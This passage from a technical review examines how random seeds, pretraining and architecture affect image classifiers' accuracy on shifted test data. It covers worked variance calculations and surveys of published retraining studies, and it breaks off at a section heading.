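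The earlier studies that Jordan cites disagree about whether starting weights or image order matters more. Starting weights mattered more in Fort and colleagues (2019), which used a learning rate below its best value, and in Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that image order mattered more.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each source of randomness on two image datasets and three tables of numerical data. New starting weights often gave a wider range of accuracies, and often more disagreement among the near-optimal networks, than a new order of training examples or new dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

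Differences in how strongly training amplifies small changes could explain part of the conflict. Kwok and colleagues found that raising the learning rate more gradually at the start makes training more stable. When training amplifies changes less, the size of the initial change matters more, and using new starting weights is a much larger change than using a new image order. This would fit Fort and colleagues' result at low learning rates, but not Bouthillier and colleagues' ranking.

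### Directions that the training data leave open

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) shows how training data can leave part of a model undetermined. The paper analyses logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The classifier multiplies each feature of an image x by a weight, adds the results to get a score w·x, and predicts the class from the score's sign. Training adjusts the weights w to minimise the sum of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the training images.

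At each step, every training image changes the weights in proportion to

y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

This is the image's own list of features, x, multiplied by a number. If a feature is zero in every training image, no step ever changes its weight. More generally, training cannot move the weights in any direction perpendicular to all the training images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that, if the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

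ŵ = w* + w⊥,

where w* depends only on the training data and w⊥ is the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every training image. Runs therefore agree on any image that is a weighted sum of training images, but they may disagree on others.

This result suggests distinguishing two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, every test image could plausibly have come from the training distribution, but some kinds of image may be more or less common than in training. For example, cats may appear indoors more or less often. In an out-of-support shift, some test images could not plausibly have come from the training distribution, such as night-time photographs when all the training photographs show daylight. If networks behaved like logistic regression, the seed would affect accuracy mainly on out-of-support shifts.

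### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose a classifier has two features. The second measures pen strokes and is zero in every training photograph, so training sets only the first weight. The second weight, w₂, keeps its random starting value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An image of the first class gets a score of 2 from the first feature. If the image is a photograph, the second feature adds nothing, so every run classifies it correctly.

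If the second feature is 1 in a sketch of the same object, the score becomes 2 + w₂, and the prediction flips when w₂ is below −2, which happens in 2.3% of runs. If the feature is 3, the score becomes 2 + 3w₂, and the prediction flips when w₂ is below −2/3, which happens in 25% of runs.

In a test set of 10,000 sketches like this one, every prediction depends on the same w₂, so a run gets the sketches either all right or all wrong. The table compares the resulting spread in accuracy across seeds with the spread that independent errors would produce.

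| Second feature | Runs that err | Spread with shared errors (points) | Spread with independent errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 25% | 43 | 0.43 |

A larger test set would shrink the values in the last column but not those in the column before it. In the variance formula, the shared weight makes the covariance between errors positive.

Including both classes reduces the spread but doesn't remove it. A run misses the first class if w₂ is strongly negative and the second if w₂ is strongly positive. If each class supplies half of the sketches and the feature is 3, about half of the runs score 100% and the rest score 50%, which gives a standard deviation of 25 points.

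Differences between runs partly cancel when the test images are unusual in different ways, as ObjectNet photographs are. If the sketches of the first class were split into 100 equal groups, and each group depended on its own undetermined weight, the spread would drop from 43 to 4.3 points.

Training data can also leave a direction undetermined when two features always occur together. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from genetics, where linear models predict a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are so strongly correlated that researchers usually keep only one from each cluster. The choice hardly affects accuracy in the population that supplied the data, but it can matter in another population, where the correlations may differ.

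D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of genetic variants. The predictors had similar errors on British test data, but their errors varied far more on non-British data. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135. These predictors differed in their variants rather than their seeds, but the mechanism is the same, because the alternatives fit the training data about equally well.

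### What weight decay would change

Most training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the two-feature example the data put no pressure on w₂, so weight decay would gradually reduce it to zero and the runs would come to agree. With weight decay λ, learning rate ηₜ at step t and momentum μ, which carries part of each step over into the next, w₂ would shrink by a factor of roughly

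exp(−λ Σηₜ / (1 − μ)).

Jordan's ImageNet recipe used λ = 0.00005 and μ = 0.9, with a learning rate that averaged about 0.25 over about 125,000 steps. These values make the exponent about −16, which would leave w₂ at less than a millionth of its starting value. Leftover starting weights of this kind therefore cannot explain why Jordan's networks differed on sketches.

Unlike the model in the example, a deep network has no separate weight for pen strokes and uses the same weights to process photographs and sketches. The photographs keep these weights from decaying to zero, but may not determine how the network responds to a sketch. If amplification leads the runs to different weights, they can respond differently to sketches even though no starting value has survived. This is a plausible extension of the theorem, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not prove it.

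Weight decay may have the opposite effect in a deep network. When Kwok and colleagues removed it from their CIFAR-10 recipe, training became more stable. So weight decay could both erase leftover starting values and strengthen the amplification.

### A model with random features

D'Amour and colleagues also analyse a model that comes closer to a neural network. It predicts a number from an input x by

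f(x) = θ·σ(Wx),

where W is a table of random weights that training never changes, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and θ contains the trained weights. When the model has more neurons than training examples, many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly. Training from θ = 0 picks the smallest of them. There are no random starting values left in θ, but the features still depend on the random draw of W.

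In the limit of very large models and datasets, two models with independent draws of W have practically the same held-out error, but the functions they compute differ almost as much as that error allows. D'Amour and colleagues chose a small constant shift x₀ to harm one particular model and added it to every test input. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of a model with another draw of W barely changed.

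The calculation proves that models with equal held-out error can have very different weaknesses. It does not show that ordinary shifts expose those weaknesses. The team designed this shift against a specific model, which is not true of ordinary shifts such as snow or a new camera.

An adversarially chosen shift could raise the error far more than a random shift of the same length. Inputs in the simulations had 80 dimensions, so a random shift would have on average 1/80 of its squared length along any given direction. If a model were vulnerable along only one direction and its error grew with the square of the shift, a random shift would raise the error by about 2.5%, compared with 200% for the adversarial shift. Real shifts are not in random directions, so this is only a rough guide to how much the adversarial choice matters.

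### When near-optimal models stay near-optimal

A theorem in Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, seems to point the other way. A Rashomon set contains all models whose loss is within some tolerance of the best. Hsu and colleagues prove that if a model is within ε/2 of the best on the training distribution D, it is within ε of the best on a shifted distribution D′, provided that

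KL(D‖D′) ≤ ε²/8.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and infinite if D produces images that D′ never does. The theorem also requires a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and the same relation between images and labels in both distributions.

The bound follows from a standard inequality. If the divergence is at most ε²/8, any model's average loss changes by at most ε/4 between the distributions. If a model's loss starts within ε/2 of the lowest, it can rise by at most ε/4 while another model's falls by at most ε/4, so the gap to the best model is at most ε. The theorem limits only this gap, so every model could still become less accurate.

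The condition allows only very small shifts. For a tolerance of two percentage points (ε = 0.02), the divergence can be at most 0.00005. If someone mixed sketches into a stream of photographs, the guarantee would hold only up to about one sketch per 20,000 images. For a test set made up entirely of sketches, the divergence is infinite.

The condition can also fail when the test set contains no new groups. In Waterbirds, the training and test sets contain the same four groups in different proportions. Even if the images within each group follow the same distribution, the group counts give a divergence of about 0.49. The theorem then guarantees only that a model's loss is within 1.99 of the best loss, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

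The random-feature result does not contradict the theorem. All inputs in that model have the same length, and even a tiny shift changes the length of nearly all of them. This makes the divergence infinite, even though each input has hardly moved. The model also uses squared error, which has no upper limit.

### Identical starting weights, different generalisation

The order of the training images can affect a deep network's final weights even when training converges, which cannot happen in logistic regression. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, with only five seeds per setting. They trained networks to decide whether two objects in an image were identical. The objects were squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs of real things. Each network trained on one kind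 of object, and the other three served as shifted tests.

A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on 6,400 images of squiggles did best, with a median accuracy over five seeds of 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on shapes and 96.7% on photographs. But one of the five seeds did much worse on all three, which the medians do not show. A CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters had the same problem with two of its five seeds.

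All runs of each model started from the same weights and differed only in their batches of training images, so the order of the images must have determined whether fine-tuning found a solution that works on other objects. One failure in five is too little evidence to estimate the failure rate, which could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%.

Tartaglini and colleagues also tried leaving the transformer's CLIP features unchanged and training only a linear classifier on them. When trained on squiggles, the classifier reached 81.9% on new squiggles but only 51% to 56% on the other objects, barely better than guessing. It could not find the general solution in the pretrained features from squiggles alone. Fine-tuning the whole network therefore had to change the features to reach the general solution, and some runs ended with a solution that did not transfer.

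### Whether interventions narrow the spread

If the training data don't determine some directions, anything that does determine them should make runs more alike on shifted images. Pretraining might do this, because it gives every run the same informed starting point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained networks with 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet. They measured how far each pretrained network's shifted accuracy exceeded the level predicted from its held-out accuracy. The largest gain on ImageNet-V2 was 1.8 points, while some networks gained substantially on ImageNet-Sketch.

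They found the same pattern with shifts they created themselves. Pretraining helped when they turned test images upside down or added a tint that the training images lacked. It did not help when tint revealed the class in the training images but not in the test images. These experiments support the idea that starting weights matter mainly outside the training distribution, but they measured accuracy, not its spread between seeds.

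Direct evidence on how pretraining affects the spread between seeds is mixed. The pretrained BiT network varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but more on reduced-contrast photographs and ObjectNet. BiT is also much larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are far more stable than newly initialized ones under small changes to their weights. However, on two of five tasks, a language model had the highest loss barriers after the longest pretraining. The same-different experiment confirms that starting from the same pretrained weights does not guarantee similar results.

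Data augmentation can constrain a direction that the original training data leaves open. In the two-feature example, suppose augmentation added random pen strokes to the training images, with positive and negative values equally common in both classes. Any nonzero w₂ would then increase the loss, so training would push w₂ to zero in every run.

The benefit of random colour changes on Camelyon17-WILDS fits this reasoning. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, Jordan found that training without augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance as training with augmentation on only 20% of the training images. Both recipes averaged 87.5% accuracy, so lower accuracy alone does not explain the larger variance. Jordan did not repeat this comparison on shifted images.

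Averaging several runs cancels some of the differences between them without changing the runs themselves. In the two-feature example, averaging the weights of ten runs would reduce the variance of w₂ to 0.1, and the share of wrong predictions when the feature is 3 would fall from 25% to below 2%.

This does not carry over directly to deep networks trained from scratch. When a high loss barrier separates two networks, averaging their weights produces a network that performs much worse than either. Weight averaging is more promising for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, because they more often lie in the same low-loss region.

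Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces disagreement between runs. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, ensembles of five networks disagreed with one another on 4.1% of images, compared with 10.7% for single networks, and the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.12 points. Another method needs less computation because it saves five versions of the network during one training run and averages their predictions. On ImageNet, it reduced disagreement from 20.7% to 14.4%, but the standard deviation of accuracy stayed at about 0.1 points. All of these figures come from held-out images without a shift, so the experiments did not test how averaging affects the spread in accuracy on shifted images.

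### How far the cause is known

Jordan writes in the paper's main text that the reason for the larger variance on shifted images is unknown. In an appendix, however, Jordan presents the ImageNet results as confirmation of the theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, noting that the variance is 13 times as large on ImageNet-Sketch, an out-of-support shift, as on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the training data.

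The main text is closer to what the evidence supports. The theory correctly predicts which of the two test sets has the larger spread, but sketches are also much harder to classify than ordinary photographs, and other explanations could predict the same order. The weight decay calculation and the same-different experiment rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which the spread comes only from starting weights that training never changed.

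Experiments on language models give stronger evidence that training data control the spread. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small models to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds for each training set. The training questions fit two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, the correct rule in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. Only the correct rule gave the right answer in the shifted test.

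All models answered every familiar question correctly, but their behaviour on the shifted test depended on extra training sentences that they only had to copy. When none of these sentences had a clause interrupting the main clause, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the grammatical rule. When about 90% of the extra sentences had this structure, the runs that stabilized scored close to either 0% or 100%, and the others switched between rules throughout training.

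Changing the data turned a failure shared by every seed into one that depended on the seed. This may help explain why removing the counterexamples from Waterbirds did not always increase the spread. The seed matters most when the data support competing rules about equally. Whether image classifiers follow the same pattern is still uncertain.

A direct test on images would need few new tools. Cohen-Wang and colleagues have already divided ImageNet-Sketch into images that resemble ImageNet photographs and images that do not. Applying Jordan's variance estimator to each part, with images of similar average difficulty, would show whether the variation between runs is concentrated in the unfamiliar part. Retraining the networks with a few sketches added to the training data would then show whether filling that gap makes the runs agree.

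## How the spread between seeds compares with differences between architectures

How much a two-point spread between seeds matters depends on whether the architectures being compared differ by twenty points or by one. Surveys of many models show how large these differences are, though most trained each model only once. One study ran each of seven pretrained networks with several seeds. Architecture accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance in accuracy on paintings and clip art, but about 82% on photographs from an unfamiliar collection. On those photographs, three networks from one family differed less from each other than each did between seeds.

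### A straight line through hundreds of models

Miller and colleagues compared the held-out and shifted accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to convolutional networks and vision transformers. Each model gives one point on a graph, based on a single run. For many shifts the points fall close to a straight line once both accuracies are on a probit scale:

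Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The table gives R² for some of the fitted lines.

| Training images | Shifted test images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 0.997 | 1,060 |
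| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

A model's effective robustness is its distance from the line, which is the part of its shifted accuracy that held-out accuracy does not predict. Suppose the line has intercept a = −0.5 and slope b = 1. A held-out accuracy of 76% is 0.71 on the probit scale, so the line predicts 0.21, or 58% accuracy on the shifted data. A model that scores 61% there is three percentage points above the line.

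In these experiments, changing the architecture, the settings, the length of training or the number of training images mostly moved models along the line, but changing the pretraining data could move them off it. Two CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, lay well above the line on every natural ImageNet shift. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) also reports separate lines for models trained on images alone and those trained on images with text. When the two families were pooled, held-out accuracy did not predict accuracy on ImageNet-A.

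Miller and colleagues derive such a line from a simple model with two classes. The images of one class centre on a point μ and those of the other on −μ, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. For a linear classifier with weights w, the accuracies then satisfy

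Φ⁻¹(shifted) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(held-out) + (β/γσ) (w·Δ)/‖w‖.

The α/γ term gives the line, and the Δ term gives the classifier's distance from it, which depends on how closely the weights happen to align with the direction of the shift. Two runs with equal held-out accuracy can therefore differ on shifted images if their weights point in different directions. With the values in the paper's simulation (d = 100,000, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ ≈ 0.032), this distance has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 2 percentage points for a classifier near 50% accuracy. The paper's theoretical model thus allows both a clear line across architectures and a noticeable spread between seeds.

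### Why the line and the seed spread are compatible

D'Amour and colleagues presented ObjectNet and ImageNet-C as examples of underspecification. Miller and colleagues reply that accuracy may vary more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but that across models it still follows ImageNet accuracy predictably. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit between accuracy on the original and corrupted data had an R² above 0.94 for eight corruptions, but only 0.44 for random pixel noise. Many corruptions followed a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues do not settle why.

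D'Amour and colleagues tabulated the seed spread of ResNet-50 on four corruptions: brightness, pixelation, contrast and motion blur. Brightness had the smallest spread and is the only one of the four among the eight clean corruptions. This suggests a link, but four corruptions on a different dataset are too few to establish one.

The two studies differ mainly in the range of held-out accuracies they cover. If shifted accuracy equals a constant plus b times held-out accuracy x, plus a scatter e unrelated to x, then

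R² = b² Var(x) / (b² Var(x) + Var(e)).

If accuracy on shifted data rises by 1 point for each point of held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1 point around that line, R² depends on how widely held-out accuracy varies. In a survey of very different models, held-out accuracy might have a standard deviation of 15 points, so R² = 225/226 = 0.996. Among 50 seeds of one recipe, its standard deviation is about 0.1 points and its range about half a point, so R² = 0.01/1.01 = 0.01. These invented inputs give R² values close to the 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 across models and the values below 0.01 that Jordan found for most pairs of test sets across seeds.

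A high R² across models therefore cannot show that seeds are unimportant. Even a scatter of 2.4 points, the seed spread of ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs, would lower the survey's R² only to 0.975. By contrast, with the same slope and range of models, the R² of 0.44 for pixel noise would imply a scatter of about 17 points, far more than any seed spread measured on ImageNet corruptions. Differences between architectures or training settings probably cause most of that scatter.

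Miller and colleagues tested one explanation by changing the pattern of the noise they added to the images. Ordinary pixel noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. When the noise varied in the same pattern as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

Changing the held-out test can also remove the linear relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. An early version of the wildlife dataset put photographs from the same burst into both the training and held-out sets. Pretrained models had similarly high held-out accuracy but varied widely on new cameras, so their results formed a nearly vertical line. The near-duplicates had probably made the held-out test too easy to separate the models. Splitting the photographs by date restored a much clearer relation.

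### Inverse relations that a survey can miss

In the largest survey of this kind, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of held-out and shifted datasets. They plotted shifted accuracy against held-out accuracy for each pair. Some plots showed a rising line, and others showed a vertical line, a horizontal line near zero shifted accuracy, or a shapeless cloud. None showed a falling line, so the team recommends improving held-out accuracy as the main way to raise shifted accuracy.

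Teney and colleagues object that, because of how a survey selects models, it can miss cases where shifted accuracy falls as held-out accuracy rises. Suppose further training raises network A's held-out accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5% while its shifted accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. Network B's held-out accuracy rises from 95.2% to 95.7% while its shifted accuracy falls from 66% to 62%. Each network loses eight points of shifted accuracy for every point of held-out accuracy it gains. If a survey records only the final versions, its data show two networks with almost equal held-out accuracy and a 14-point gap on shifted images, which looks like a vertical line when shifted accuracy is plotted against held-out accuracy.

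Pooling the retrained classifiers on Camelyon17-WILDS had this effect. Teney and colleagues add that testing more architectures may not solve the problem, because different architectures often learn to rely on the same simple features.

They attribute falling lines to misspecification, meaning that training teaches the model to rely on a feature that is harmful after the shift, like the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs. Every run can fail in this way, so misspecification need not cause any spread between seeds.

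Teney and colleagues give one dataset as a counterexample and do not know how common such cases are. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) provides another, using satellite images with misleading regional patterns. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them perfectly, networks with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive when the labels were correct or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the errors. An architecture's position relative to a line therefore depends partly on its training data and on when training stops, so comparisons of architectures should hold both fixed.

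### Splitting the variance between architectures and seeds

When a study trains several seeds of several architectures, it can divide the variance of shifted accuracy into two parts. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) uses the same decomposition to separate the effect of the training seed from that of a later procedure for removing training data. If Y is the accuracy of a run and A its architecture,

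Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)].

The between-architecture variance, σ²_arch, is the variance of the architectures' true mean accuracies. The between-seed variance, σ²_seed, is the average variance in accuracy among runs of the same architecture. The intraclass correlation, σ²_arch / (σ²_arch + σ²_seed), is the share of the total variance that comes from architecture.

In this invented example, each architecture has three runs.

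| Architecture | Shifted accuracies (%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40, 42, 44 | 42 | 4 |
| Q | 45, 47, 49 | 47 | 4 |
| R | 50, 52, 54 | 52 | 4 |

The between-seed variance is 4. The three architecture means have a variance of 25, but each mean of three runs includes a third of the seed variance, so the between-architecture variance is 25 − 4/3 ≈ 23.7. Architecture accounts for 23.7/27.7, or 86%, of the total variance. The standard deviation is 4.9 points between architectures and 2 points between seeds.

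The share of the variation in accuracy attributed to architecture depends on which architectures a study includes. Adding one obsolete network with 10% accuracy would raise that share without changing the spread between seeds.

### ResNet-50 and BiT

D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNet-50 runs and 30 BiT runs allow a direct comparison between the seed spread and the architecture difference on corrupted images. In the table, the seed spread is the square root of the average of the two networks' variances. The published spreads have only one decimal place, so the ratios are approximate.

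| Test set | Gap between networks | Seed spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 35.8 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Reduced contrast | 37.1 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 41.5 | 0.75 | 55 |
| Changed brightness | 11.6 | 0.25 | 45 |
| ObjectNet | 26.1 | 0.4 | 70 |

No plausible seed could make ResNet-50 overtake BiT on any of these tests. But BiT is also larger, had more pretraining data and scores 10.3 points higher on ordinary photographs. If both networks lay on a probit line with a slope of 1, BiT's higher held-out accuracy alone would predict that it scores 40% on ObjectNet and 32% on pixelated photographs. That would leave about 12 points of the ObjectNet gap and 23 points of the pixelation gap unexplained. The true slopes may differ, and the unexplained part still includes the effects of size and pretraining data.

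### Seven architectures with three seeds each

A fairer test compares architectures with the same pretraining data and similar held-out accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, by Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), has the results needed for this. The team fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks and published results over three seeds for seven of them, all pretrained on the standard ImageNet photographs: three ResNets, two ConvNeXts (newer convolutional networks) and two vision transformers.

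Each dataset combines several kinds of image, and the networks trained on all but one. The held-out images were artworks in PACS and OfficeHome and clip art in DomainNet, so these are rendition shifts. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and the held-out images were one of those collections, so this is a new-source shift. Splitting the variance of the published accuracies gives these figures, with spreads in percentage points.

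| Dataset | Spread between architectures | Spread between seeds | Ratio | Architecture's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3.8 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 97% |
| OfficeHome | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 98% |
| DomainNet | 5.1 | 0.4 | 12 | 99% |
| VLCS | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 82% |

Naganuma and colleagues call the effect of the seed negligible, which is fair for the three rendition datasets but not for the ResNets on VLCS. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 scored 73.9%, 72.7% and 73.7% there, with seed spreads of 1.3 to 2.1 points, so we can't tell from these runs which ResNet is best. The seed spread also depends on the architecture, since the ConvNeXts and transformers had spreads of only 0.2 to 0.5 points on the same images.

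Part of the spread between architectures reflects differences in held-out accuracy. The next table therefore lists every pair of networks whose held-out accuracies differ by at most half a point. DomainNet has no such pair.

| Dataset | Networks | Held-out gap | Shifted gap | Seed spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | 0.03 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| PACS | ConvNeXt small, base | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
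| PACS | ResNet-101, ResNet-152 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| PACS | ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | 0.39 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| OfficeHome | ConvNeXt small, base | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-152, small transformer | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| OfficeHome | ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| VLCS | ConvNeXt small, base | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| VLCS | ResNet-50, base transformer | 0.42 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

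With three seeds per network, the gap between two networks has to exceed about 2.3 times the seed spread to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Six of the nine pairs meet this threshold. Matching networks on held-out accuracy shrinks the differences between architectures, but the remaining gaps are often several times the seed spread. On PACS, the two networks closest in held-out accuracy differ by 0.03 points on held-out images and by 6.4 points on artworks.

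Sampling noise from the limited number of test images may account for much of the spread between seeds. PACS has 9,991 images in four groups, or about 2,500 per group, which allows noise of up to about 0.6 points at these accuracies. Without this noise, the spread between seeds on PACS could be well below 0.7 points, which would make the ratio of architecture differences to seed spread higher.

As with BiT, the seeds affected only the fine-tuning, so repeating the pretraining might narrow or widen the gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. ResNet-152 also has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-50.

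### How large architecture and pretraining effects are in bigger surveys

Wenzel and colleagues compared nine pretrained architectures, but did not repeat any configuration with new seeds because of the computation required. Averaged over their datasets, the error on shifted images ranged from 36.4% for DeiT, a vision transformer, to 44.3% for DenseNet-169, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points across the nine. ResNet-50 and a standard vision transformer had the same average held-out error, 12.4%, but their average errors on shifted images were 40.6% and 38.4%.

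Seeds are unlikely to explain much of these differences, since most of the averages cover more than 100 experiments. A seed spread of 2 points per network would shrink to 0.2 points in an average over 100 independent runs. The spread would be somewhat larger here because the same network often appears in several tests. The 2.2-point gap is harder to attribute to architecture, because the transformer was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Wenzel and colleagues warn that differences in pretraining prevent a firm conclusion about architecture.

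The lack of repeated seeds matters more on individual datasets. Where the points formed a vertical line, the order of the models seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. If some architectures were more robust in general, they should have ranked highest consistently. The order may have changed because each architecture suits different shifts or because much of it depended on the seed, and one run per model is not enough to tell which.

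Differences in pretraining come with larger accuracy gaps than those in most of the matched comparisons. On OfficeHome, Naganuma and colleagues report 62.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 87.4% for a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images. That 24.7-point gap is about 30 times the seed spread on that dataset. On VLCS, the best network led ResNet-50 by 5.8 points, about five times the seed spread. In both cases, the better network was larger and also trained on more data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

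The pretraining recipe also matters when the architecture stays the same. Newer recipes raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to about 81%. After fine-tuning, one of them consistently improved accuracy on the shifted datasets, but several others often reduced it. Fine-tuning settings can also matter. Naganuma and colleagues took the standard ResNet-50 result on PACS, 88.1%, from earlier work, but their own runs averaged 82.8% over three seeds, a difference four times the network's spread between seeds.

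### Tissue images, corruptions and ImageNet renditions

On Camelyon17-WILDS, the balance between architecture and seed depends on the training recipe. The change in R² from single runs to ten-run averages gives a rough estimate of it. Let the variance that the line explains be 1, and let A and S be the additional variances due to architecture and seed. Averaging reduces S to S/10. With random colour changes during training, this gives

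1/(1 + A + S) = 0.77 and 1/(1 + A + S/10) = 0.95.

Solving gives S ≈ 0.27 and A ≈ 0.03, so by this estimate seeds account for about 90% of the scatter. With ordinary training to convergence, the same calculation gives a seed share near zero. These shares are rough because R² is uncertain and averaging also changes the held-out accuracies slightly.

The evidence on corruptions lacks a comparison of two architectures with the same training data, similar held-out accuracy and several seeds each. The eight ResNet-18 seeds in *Suppress and Diversify* still give some idea of how large a gap between architectures would need to be to exceed seed variation. Their mean accuracy over the ImageNet-C corruptions has a standard deviation of 1.0 points, or 0.5 without the one exceptionally good seed. The same seeds also did best on corrupted copies of the ImageNet-V2 photographs, with a correlation of 0.99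 between the two sets of scores, so the differences are not due to the particular test photographs. If one architecture led by one point in mean corruption accuracy after a single run, its lead would be no larger than a typical difference between seeds of this ResNet-18 recipe.

The same kind of comparison is missing for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Architectures with equal ImageNet accuracy may differ little on natural ImageNet shifts, since Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on these shifts followed ordinary ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly. Jordan's seed spreads on the three sets are also small, at 0.18 to 0.26 points. A one-point gap between two such architectures would be about four to six times the seed spread, while a quarter-point gap would be about the same size as the spread.

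## What a comparison based on one run can show

When each recipe is run only once, the significance of a lead depends on its size relative to the variation between seeds. A one-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch is probably real. On pixelated photographs, a recipe that is truly one point better would lose a single-run comparison about 38% of the time. On images from the Camelyon17-WILDS test hospital, it would lose about 46% of the time.

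### Chance gaps and run counts

Suppose two recipes have the same true mean accuracy and the same seed spread s, and a researcher trains each one once. The variances of the two scores add up, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(s² + s²) = √2 s. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the gap exceeds

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77 s

in 5% of such comparisons. With unequal spreads, √(s_A² + s_B²) takes the place of √2 s.

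Averaging n runs per recipe reduces the standard deviation of the gap to s√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference D at the 5% level, D must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times that standard deviation. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 leaves room for the measured gap to fall somewhat short of D. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 × 2.80² × s²/D² ≈ 15.7 s²/D².

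The table applies both formulas to spreads from the retraining experiments.

| Test set | Seed spread (points) | Single-run gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Runs per recipe to detect one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 0.7 | 3 or 4 |
| Mean over ImageNet-C | 1.0 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 6.7 | 90 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS, fifth hospital | 6.4 | 18 | 640 |

The formula gives only about one run for sketches, but a researcher with so few runs must also estimate the spread between seeds from them, which requires a stricter threshold. The 0.7-point threshold for sketches also leaves out sampling noise, which on 50,000 images could raise it to at most 0.94 points.

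The Camelyon17 row is the least certain, because its spread comes from ten runs whose accuracies probably don't follow a bell curve. Even training 640 networks per recipe would show only which recipe does better on those ten slides. Knopov and Shvai point out that if one method happens to suit a particular test sample, extra runs neither remove nor reveal that advantage.

When the true difference between two recipes is small, a significant result from single runs exaggerates it. If one recipe is truly one point better on pixelated photographs, its lead has to reach 6.7 points to count as significant, so any significant lead is at least 6.7 times the true difference. Comparing recipes on many corruptions also raises the chance of a false positive. If two equal recipes had independent results on the 15 corruptions, at least one corruption would show a "significant" gap 54% of the time.

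### Why three runs are a poor guide to the spread

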